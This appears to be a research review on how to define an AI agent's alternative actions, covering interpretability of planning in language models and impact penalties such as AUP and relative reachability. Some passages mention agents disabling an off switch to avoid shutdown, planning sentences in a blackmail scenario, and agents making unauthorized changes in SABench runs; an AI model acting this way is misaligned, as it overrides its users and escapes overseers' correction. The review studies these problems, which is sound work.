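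The plan may still have mattered after one step, because the experiment leaves out much of its indirect influence. The replay keeps every action the agent took, including those it took because of the plan, and the thoughts written alongside them may repeat parts of the plan. The two histories also differ in length, and in Qwen3 the difference grew over time instead of shrinking.

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta shortened the agent's history. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history and in 22.0% when the program kept only the initial instructions and the four most recent messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help; the agent succeeded in 20.7% of runs. It presumably also needed to know which steps it had completed and where it had left things.

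The influence of a written intention may also depend on how settled the choice already is. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) adds a sentence to an agent's reasoning stating that its second-choice move is correct, then makes the agent choose immediately. Across 240 points in the reasoning, the sentence had less effect when the agent was already confident. Much of this pattern came from confidence rising as the reasoning went on, but a weaker relationship remained after controlling for position. Since the agent had to choose at once, the test can't show whether further reasoning would have restored the original choice.

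Deleting the text of a plan may not stop the agent from following it, as with the planning sentences in the blackmail scenario. An agent that has closed the shop and copied the records can still see that it took those steps and may finish the move anyway. To measure how much worse the agent does if it drops the plan at step three, an experimenter has to make it do something else at that step, such as reopening the shop on the old server, and check that it doesn't return to the move later.

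## Internal computations: the rhyme chosen before the line is written

If deleting a plan's text doesn't stop an agent from following it, the plan may exist somewhere other than the text. One proposal is to look for the agent's alternatives inside the network. On this view, a model settles what it will do before it writes anything, and the tokens only carry out that decision. An experimenter who wants to find out what the model would otherwise have done should replace the internal decision and let the model generate text from there.

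### A carrot and a rabbit

The best-known evidence comes from a rhyming couplet. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They analysed the model's activations using *features*, patterns that tend to appear with one concept, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit".

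Replacing only the last token would have given a different alternative, "His hunger was like a starving habit", which makes little sense because the words before the rhyme lead the reader to expect an animal. Suppressing the feature changed those words too.

The result also depends on which feature the experimenter suppresses. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line still rhymed but no longer ended with an animal. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, when they instead suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar", which is still a hungry animal but doesn't rhyme.

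Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some. In a separate test on 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

### Probing, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line. Given an activation vector $h$, the probe calculates $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ but does not change the language model.

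The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the newline. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did much better in couplets than in ordinary text, where they did about as well as guessing from word frequencies. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes also predicted the rhyme more accurately from the newline than from the first token of the new line.

As with the subgoals in the grid model, being able to read the rhyme from the newline's activation doesn't show that the model uses it. The activation might contain the rhyme only because the model attends to the preceding word at that position, without any later computation using it.

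Steering tests whether the information matters by adding a vector to the activation:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{target}}-\bar h_{\text{source}})$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{source}}$ is the average activation at that position in lines with the original rhyme, $\bar h_{\text{target}}$ is the average in lines with the desired rhyme, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) obtained another steering vector by editing a description of an activation. They trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. For the carrot couplet, they took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the newline and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered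 with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions, which made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and one completion was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded in another run. Ma and Rui ran each model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The next table gives the share of lines that used the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

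| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Patching the newline worked best at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme. They traced the move to five attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text. Patching the rhyme information through these heads alone changed 57% of lines, or about 90% of the full effect, while patching random heads changed none.

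These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The experiment also counted only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the model began preparing for that rhyme earlier in the line.

In the other models, patching the last word is hard to interpret as replacing a decision. The patch changes the model's record of the text it has just processed, so the result is roughly what the model would have written if the first line had ended in "fear". In terms of Zhang's contrast $\Delta_u$, the patch changes the prior state $z_u$ instead of the unit that follows it.

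### Planning or improvising

A model could also produce a rhyme by improvising, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyming word only at the end. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as a plan for a later token only if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is future-token encoding. When the feature's direction is passed through the matrix that turns activations into token scores, the later token must be among the highest-scoring ones. The second condition is precursor influence. Subtracting a multiple of that direction at an earlier position must change the next token and at least one token between that one and the later token, and must remove the later token from the text. The model is improvising if a feature encodes the later token but affects it only just before the model writes it.

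By this test, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" made a difference only at the last token. Other features responded to sounds such as "et" and to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", which together would favour "habit".

Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the name of the list, it wrote a comma so that it could add a sorting rule containing that 1. When the researchers suppressed an earlier feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

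Closing the bracket left no room for the sorting rule, though, so suppressing any feature that promoted the comma might have removed the "1" in the same way. The case for a plan therefore depends heavily on the feature's encoding of "1", but some features that passed both conditions had only one relevant token among their top ten.

Strong steering can also make a model write nonsense, which changes the intermediate tokens and removes the planned token. In one test, the model wrote little except the word "the". Nainani and colleagues labelled such cases "can't say" because the intervention may have broken the model instead of removing a plan.

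*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also sets two conditions for a plan. The plan must cause the later word (forward planning) and cause the model to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). If a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", an early representation of Austin may cause the last word. But the model could write "is" without knowing the capital, so this would not be backward planning.

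The simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when the planned word required it. Setting the larger model's features for such planned words to zero made "an" less likely. Smaller models had similar features, and multiplying the activations of those features by five often corrected the article.

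### Why the studies disagree

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan implicitly. Hanna and Ameisen, however, found little backward planning in couplets, even in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3.

Part of the disagreement is about where to intervene. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui got the same result for Gemma3 27B, but they treated only an effect at the newline as evidence of a move towards planning. They reserved the term "causally active planning site" for positions where patching redirects the rhyme.

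Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by taking a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removing its last word and hiding the first line. They then had the model supply a new last word. In all 23 models, the new word matched the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have favoured that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model towards a new rhyme while it supplied the last word. The model produced the new rhyme equally often whether the preceding words came from a steered or an unsteered run. But the steering was still promoting that rhyme, so the preceding words may have had little further effect. Hanna and Ameisen's test could therefore miss preparation in those words that Maar and colleagues' test would detect.

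Maar and colleagues' test doesn't show when the preparation began. A model might write most of a line freely, choose "night" near the end and then write "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen found something like this in Qwen-3. Features that detect that a line is about to end make the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line, and in a minority of couplets, features for a specific word appear shortly before that word. Both sets of results fit models that prepare their rhymes over a few words instead of a whole line.

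Planning also varies with the task. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry information about the rhyme contribute little when the model chooses between "a" and "an" while answering a question. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each task, depending on how much planning improves their predictions in training. If so, finding a plan at a newline in poetry is weak evidence that an agent makes a similar internal decision before a tool call.

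### Reasoning in continuous vectors

In all these experiments, the text provides positions at which to intervene, but some models do part of their reasoning without text. In a design that Hao and colleagues described in 2024, the model feeds its final activation back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token, and may do this several times before it writes again.

An experimenter can still count passes through the network, but no word or punctuation mark shows where one step of reasoning ends. One pass might contain half an inference or several inferences.

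Resampling also fails here because, unless the designers add noise, the earlier text and vectors fully determine each reasoning vector, and repeating a step gives the same one. With a fresh sample as the reference action, $\Delta_u$ would be zero for every such step, even if the answer depended entirely on these steps. The hidden-state reasoning model discussed earlier samples a marker when it starts reasoning in vectors, so we could resample its decision to start, but not the reasoning that follows.

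Another difficulty is deciding when two vectors count as the same step, since a vector can change slightly without affecting anything. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a set of harmless changes that could help. If $\psi$ is the rest of the network's computation and $X$ is a set of activations, this set is

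$$\mathcal N(\psi,X)=\{v:\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\text{ for all }x\in X\}.$$

Two vectors could count as the same alternative if their difference lies in this set, but whether it does would still depend on which situations the experimenter includes. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a patch gives the expected class in one context but, in another, gives a different class that the context would not naturally produce. An experimenter who tested only the first context would miss the second result.

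### States the model never enters

Replacing an activation can also put the model in a state it never enters by itself. Suppose that a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, with one activation at the far right and another at the top. If we combine the horizontal value of the first with the vertical value of the second, the new point is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc, even though each value occurs naturally. Steering can move activations even further, and Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

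An unnatural state is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on what the network computes, but it can also activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues describe a tiny network in which one unit is silent for every natural example of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one example of B makes the network classify it as A, but only because that unit switches on. The experimenter sees the expected answer and may wrongly conclude that the network normally classifies inputs as A this way.

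*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described such an illusion for patches that change only one direction in activation space. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which patching a single direction reduced the score difference between two answers by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer changed it by only 8%. Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. A large gap between the two patches also doesn't prove an illusion, because a direction validated by the original researchers had a larger effect than the full patch too.

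Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this problem arises. They added hidden pathways to four language models and used an algorithm to search for directions that would change a pronoun from "he" to "she" or the reverse. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of the algorithm's successes depended mainly on those pathways. But in the same models without added pathways, none of the successful patches that copied a complete activation from another run relied on out-of-range neurons.

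This favours Ma and Rui's method, which also copies activations from natural runs, over a search for whichever direction works best. The reassurance is limited, though, because Liu and Chen's check caught at most 2.6% of cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural. The patched couplet could be such a case, because the newline's activation is natural in the "fear" run but never naturally follows a line ending in "fright". Liu and Chen also studied pronouns and grammar in models of up to 7 billion parameters, not rhymes in a model of 27 billion.

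Whether an intervention can put the model in an unnatural state depends on the claim. An unnatural state is acceptable if the claim is only that someone can control a model's rhymes through the newline. To show that the model normally rhymes this way, the intervention must use the model's ordinary mechanism. A claim about what the model would otherwise have done also requires that the model could have reached the new state from the same prompt.

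### Altering a model and choosing otherwise

That last requirement is hard to meet. A transformer computes essentially the same activations every time it processes the same text, and at the newline the sampler has not yet drawn any tokens for the second line. No ordinary run on the carrot prompt therefore reaches the newline with "rabbit" suppressed. The researchers suppressed it by changing the model, and it is not obvious that the model could have done anything to cause the same change.

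One reply is that people's decisions also depend on physical states. If a person had decided differently, her brain would presumably have been in a different state, and setting that state from outside may be the only way to study the different decision. This is a good reason not to dismiss an intervention merely because it came from outside. But we usually suppose that a person could have reached the other state by thinking further, and a model at the newline has no further step in which to do so.

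A more modest reply is to check whether the original model might have done what the altered model does. If the original Haiku, sampled many times, sometimes ends the couplet with "habit", then suppressing "rabbit" produces an outcome within the model's ordinary range, though through a different computation. "Mouse" is less likely to be in that range, because it doesn't rhyme with "grab it" as the couplet requires.

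An experimenter could also take the replacement from another first line that naturally leads the model to prepare "habit". This would resemble replacing a sentence in a model's reasoning with one the same model wrote in another context. In the blackmail study, such sentences had much less effect than ones sampled at the same point, so a replacement is not on-policy just because it comes from the same model.

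The features at the newline may not represent a final choice. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active there, which suggests that they were candidates. If the model samples "His hunger was a" instead of "His hunger was like", the line may end in "habit" without any intervention. In that case, the first point where the model could have produced a different line is a sampled token. The activations at the newline are part of the state before that action, and they help explain which continuations were likely.

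It is more reasonable to call an activation an action when the system samples it. In the grid and ant experiments, the controllers that switch subgoals use a policy that samples an internal code from a distribution and could have sampled a different one. An ordinary transformer does not sample its activation at the newline.

By this criterion, the tokens of the rabbit couplet had no alternatives either, because Lindsey and colleagues produced it by taking the most likely token at every step. However, the model also computed a score for every token it didn't write, so we can calculate how likely each would have been with ordinary sampling. It doesn't compute such scores for alternative activations.

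## Impact measures: one clean-up script against five deletions

Designers can usually describe the task they want an agent to do, but they can't list everything it should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalizing any change to the environment, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. Later impact measures compare what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If a measure makes this comparison separately for each action, the total measured impact can depend on what counts as one action.

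### Reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how much harder it becomes for the agent to reach other states. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. If the agent needs at least $N$ steps to get there, $R(x;y)$ is $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), it is simply the chance that the agent can get there at all. If $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the baseline state, the relative reachability penalty is

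$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

This is the average loss of reachability over the set $\mathcal S$ of all states. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it gives breaking one vase the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a list of auxiliary goals, and call their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could expect to earn on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the no-op. Then

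$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

and the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the overall size of the auxiliary rewards.

AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Suppose an agent disables its off switch when its operators are about to shut it down. It can now earn more reward on nearly every goal than if it had done nothing, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

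The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designers care about. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the current state with the state when the agent was switched on, so it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The customer will eat the sushi, which is irreversible, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

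The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Using this baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer but creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

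The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It penalizes the agent only once for rescuing the vase, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The AUP formula uses this baseline.

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five grid worlds. The starting-state version stopped a pallet it should have left alone, and the inaction version put the vase back. The stepwise version passed all five tests when it also looked several steps ahead. The agent had five actions in every world, four moves and a no-op, so nobody had to decide what counted as one action.

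### Five deletions

An example invented for this report shows what happens when someone has to decide which unit counts as an action. An agent is clearing a folder of five files. Each file is needed for one auxiliary goal worth 1, and deletion is permanent. The agent can make five calls that delete one file each, or run one script that deletes all five. Suppose that doing nothing changes nothing and that there is no discounting.

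Before the first call, the agent could still achieve all five goals, so the scale is 5 and the scaled penalty is $1/5$. Before the second call, the scale is 4, and so on. For relative reachability, a state is a list of the files that still exist. There are 32 such lists, and each deletion halves the number the agent can still reach.

| Action | AUP penalty, unscaled | AUP penalty, scaled | Relative reachability |
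|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Second call | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third call | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Fourth call | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Fifth call | 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| All five calls | 5 | 2.28 | 0.97 |
| One script | 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The unscaled penalty and relative reachability each give the same total for the script and the five calls, but the scaled penalty is more than twice as high for the calls. If clearing the folder earns a reward of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the script is worth $1-0.67=0.33$ and the five calls are worth $1-0.67\times2.28=-0.53$. The agent would run the script, but if it had only the single-file tool, it would do better to leave the folder alone.

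This difference comes from dividing the penalty by a scale that shrinks as the agent deletes files. Turner and colleagues also let designers use the penalty for some mild action as the scale. If that action is deleting one file, the scale stays at 1, and the total penalty is 5 for both the clean-up script and the five separate deletions.

A safety filter might instead limit the penalty for each action. With a limit of 2 on the unscaled penalty, the filter allows all five calls but blocks the script, although they delete the same files. Scaling doesn't solve this problem, because the script and the fifth call both have a scaled penalty of 1, so any limit that blocks the script also blocks the deletion of the last file.

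A budget for the whole run avoids this problem if the penalty is unscaled. With a budget of 4, the agent can neither run the script nor make the fifth call. But with the scaled penalty and a budget of 2, it can run the script but can't finish the job with separate calls, because the penalties for the first four calls add up to 1.28 and the fifth would bring the total to 2.28.

### When splitting an action changes the total

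The unscaled totals agree because each goal's value falls once and never recovers. More generally, let $V_i(s)$ be the value of goal $i$ in state $s$, and suppose that a run passes through the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n$. If doing nothing leaves the state unchanged, each step costs the sum of the changes in these values. By the triangle inequality,

$$\sum_i\big|V_i(s_n)-V_i(s_0)\big|\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_i\big|V_i(s_k)-V_i(s_{k-1})\big|.$$

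The left side is the penalty if the whole run counts as one action, and the right side is the total penalty if each step counts separately. Merging steps can therefore lower the unscaled penalty but never raise it. The two sides are equal when no value both rises and falls during the run.

Suppose an agent moves a file out of its folder and then moves it back. A payroll program needs the file in that folder, and the goal's value is 1 when the file is there and 0 when it is not. Each move changes that value by 1, so a measure that counts both losses and gains gives a total of 2 if the agent makes the moves in two calls and 0 if one script makes both. A measure that counts only losses gives 1 for the two calls and 0 for the script.

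However, this example only works if the value depends on the file's current location. AUP calculates each auxiliary value as if the agent will pursue that goal optimally from the next step on. Without discounting, an agent that can move the file back has lost nothing, so the penalty for both moves is 0. More generally, if there is no discounting and the no-op is harmless, an optimal value can never rise, because the best plan from any state already includes any action that would raise it. The unscaled total penalty is then the same however we divide the run. If a discount factor of 0.9 makes the file worth 0.9 while it is one move away, the total penalty is 0.2 for two calls and 0 for the script.

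When values do rise, scaling can have the opposite effect and penalise one action more than several separate ones. Suppose values are calculated assuming the agent's usual behaviour, one file is usable, and the agent unexpectedly repairs four more. Repairing all four in one action gives a penalty of $4/1=4$, while repairing them separately gives a total of $1+1/2+1/3+1/4\approx2.08$.

Another kind of penalty counts only the change in distance from a fixed baseline. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes one such measure whose total depends only on the final state. Moving the file out then adds 1 to the penalty and moving it back subtracts 1, so the total is 0 either way. But the subtraction also gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt. If the measure discounts per action, the number of actions matters again. With a discount factor of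 0.9 per action, a final distance of 5 contributes $0.9^5\times5=2.95$ after five calls and $0.9\times5=4.5$ after one script. Discounting per deletion, as with options, would remove this difference.

### Which token carries the penalty

Suppose the agent writes the script as a single message, and the harness runs it when the model emits the token that ends the message. Nothing on the disk changes before then. If we treat each token as an action and assume optimal behaviour afterwards, the agent could still finish the message harmlessly, for example by adding a setting that only lists the files. All five goals therefore keep their full value until the final token, so that token gets a penalty of 5 and every other token gets 0.

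The whole penalty therefore falls on an end marker that the model also uses for harmless messages. If an earlier token rules out every harmless ending, the penalty falls on that token instead.

The result changes if the agent's learned policy writes the rest of the message. This resembles actualism, because the result then depends on what the agent would do. Suppose the chance the agent will delete the files is 10% before it starts writing, 60% once it has written the name of the deletion command, 95% once it has named the folder, and 100% when it ends the message. The expected number of surviving files falls from 4.5 to 2, then to 0.25, then to 0. The penalties for the three steps are 2.5, 1.75 and 0.25, so most of the total now comes from writing the command's name.

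The total is 4.5 because the agent already had a 10% chance of deleting the files. This calculation doesn't need a special no-op token. If the reference is a fresh token sampled from the same policy, its expected value is the value of the text so far.

But adding up these changes can penalize an agent for changing a command partway through writing it. Suppose the agent writes the name of the deletion command, which raises the chance of deletion to 60%, and then completes it as a harmless command. The expected number of surviving files goes from 4.5 to 2 and then to 5, so the total penalty is $2.5+3=5.5$. This is more than the penalty for deleting everything, although all the files survive. If the whole message counts as one action, the penalty is only 0.5.

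### What it means to do nothing

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A robot can stand still, but every token in a language model's vocabulary changes the text. Naiff and Goel mention an empty string as a possible no-op. In a loop like Codex's, however, a message without a tool call ends the run, so an agent that sent an empty message would give up the task instead of pausing.

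| Unit | Possible no-op | Why it may still change something |
|---|---|---|
| Token | End the message here | The harness may run an unfinished command |
| Sentence | Leave the sentence out | The next sentence may express the same idea |
| Message | Send an empty message | The run may end |
| Tool call | Skip the call and tell the model so | The model may try another route |
| Plan | Take no further steps | The work may remain half finished |
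| Activation | Set it to zero or to an average | The network may enter an unnatural state |

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction probably leads to a crash. The agent moving a shop to a new server has a similar problem if it stops halfway.

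Some environments offer no way to do nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty like AUP's to language models playing the MACHIAVELLI games, with the choice that has the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. This baseline is sensible for a safety system, but the penalty no longer measures how much the agent changed the game compared with doing nothing.

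### Delayed effects

So far, doing nothing has left the files as they were. Now suppose the agent schedules the clean-up script for midnight. Right after the scheduling call, it could still cancel the script, so the optimal value of every goal is unchanged and the penalty for the call is 0. If the agent then waits, all five files disappear at midnight. They would also have disappeared if it had done nothing at that step, so the penalty for waiting is 0 too.

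Turner and colleagues found the same problem when an agent could avoid shutdown by disabling a switch within two steps. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. So the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1, although the choice is between staying on and shutting down.

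The proposed remedy is to look ahead with *inaction rollouts*. In one simulation, the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps. In another, it does nothing throughout. The penalty is based on the difference between the agent's prospects at the end of each. For the scheduled script, the files are gone in the first simulation and intact in the second, so the scheduling call receives a penalty of 5.

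Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, object that rollouts still give the agent no reason to prevent a delayed effect it has already set in motion. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

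AUP can even penalize an agent more for preventing a loss than for allowing it. Once the agent has scheduled the script, five files will be lost if it does nothing. Cancelling the script saves them, but because AUP also penalizes gains, this adds another 5 to the penalty. Scheduling and then cancelling the script brings a total penalty of 10, twice the penalty for scheduling it and letting it run. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize the cancellation.

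With a larger unit that counts scheduling and cancelling as one action, all the files survive in both simulations and the penalty is 0. Likewise, if leaving the house and closing the door count as one action, that action has a lower penalty than leaving the door open, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Krakovna and colleagues reach a similar result by running the baseline from the beginning of the episode. Naiff and Goel point out that if an agent commits to a policy for several steps, comparing those steps as a whole with inaction amounts to using the inaction baseline within them. When the unit is the entire run, the stepwise baseline and the inaction baseline are the same.

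But offsetting then returns as well. An action that lifts the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back counts as having no lasting impact, although the vase still breaks. We want the agent to close the door it opened but not to put the vase back on the belt, and we can't distinguish these cases by the length of the unit. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains complete, such as when the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues reply that this could make the agent ignore other side effects, or resist shutdown to keep collecting the reward.

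Lindner and colleagues also object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. Under that assumption, for example, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing. They suggest assuming instead that the agent follows its current policy. For the shop, the penalty would then account for the reopening that normally follows the closure, and it would also depend on how reliably the agent finishes what it starts.

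### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent can influence the future. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry about a later state. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

Turner and colleagues reject empowerment as an impact measure partly because it is too sensitive to how the actions are encoded. In the five-file example, an agent with a tool that deletes one file or does nothing can reach six states in one action, or $\log_2 6\approx2.6$ bits. With a script that can delete any selection of files, it can reach 32 states, or 5 bits. Over five actions, both agents can reach all 32. AUP with a shrinking scale has a similar weakness, since its penalties total 2.28 for five single deletions and 1 for the script.

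Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a version of empowerment that depends on the agent's actual policy. It averages

$$\log\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s_*$ is a state some random number of steps later. The denominator averages over the actions that the agent would take in that state. The reference is therefore a fresh sample from its own policy, and nobody has to define a no-op.

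Song and colleagues estimate the ratio from text by training networks to match earlier observations with later ones, with and without the action, and taking the difference between the two scores. In grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the ratio directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

Song and colleagues then tested agents on a shop's administration site where the agents had to find a username and password. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which is negative because of the approximation. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. They suggest this is because a username gives no access until the agent also enters the password. If a tool submitted both together,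 the gain would belong to one action.

A high empowerment score can also come from useless behaviour. In one set of customer-service tasks, smaller models scored higher than a larger model because they invented various invalid tool calls, which returned different error messages.

This measure also does not reflect how much damage an action does. If an agent *always* runs the clean-up script in a given situation, running it carries no information and scores 0, even though it deletes five files. Resampling misses habitual errors for the same reason. If the agent runs the script half the time and otherwise leaves the files alone, running it scores one bit, whether it deletes five files or five thousand.

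### Penalties and guards for language agents

Some recent work penalizes specific harms instead of change in general. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that grant each other favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. Penalizing this harm reduced its rate among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less often. The unit here is a favour, and the penalty covers harm to the absent team, so the study provides little evidence about effects that the designers did not anticipate.

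Other systems check individual tool calls before they run. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block calls whose effects are hard to reverse, and labels that describe to a model what a tool can do. A census of 98,291 registered tools found that such labels were common but too coarse to describe what a call does. This is a particular problem for scripts, because a script-running tool has the same label whether the script lists files or deletes them.

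The same work trained small models to ask for confirmation before risky calls. A model trained without effect labels tied this habit to tool names and lost much of it with new tools. Such a model might ask before using a familiar `delete` tool but not before running a script that deletes the same files.

### Impact and authorization

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, which tests whether agents make changes the user did not authorize. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the agent may make, and a program compares this list with the changes in the agent's log. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs contained at least one unauthorized change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

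In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorized change. In one kind of task, for example, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

More than half of the violations came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, and any change it makes before asking counts as a violation, even if it chooses the right email. The violation rate was 38.8% for these tasks and 8.4% for the others. Three people who checked a sample agreed that clarification was necessary in 10 of 13 ambiguous tasks, so some of the violations are debatable.

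SABench measures authorization, not impact, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that the benchmark does not assess realized harm. It counts both an unnecessary comment on a ticket and a confidential email to the wrong company as violations, but separately reports whether anyone outside the workspace could see the change. Violations visible outside the workspace occurred in 7.6% of runs.

Either kind of measure can penalize a run that the other does not. If a user asks an agent to delete all five files, SABench's rule would count no violation, but AUP would penalize the loss of five goals. If the agent moves a meeting without permission and then moves it back, the final calendar is unchanged, but the run contains a violation.

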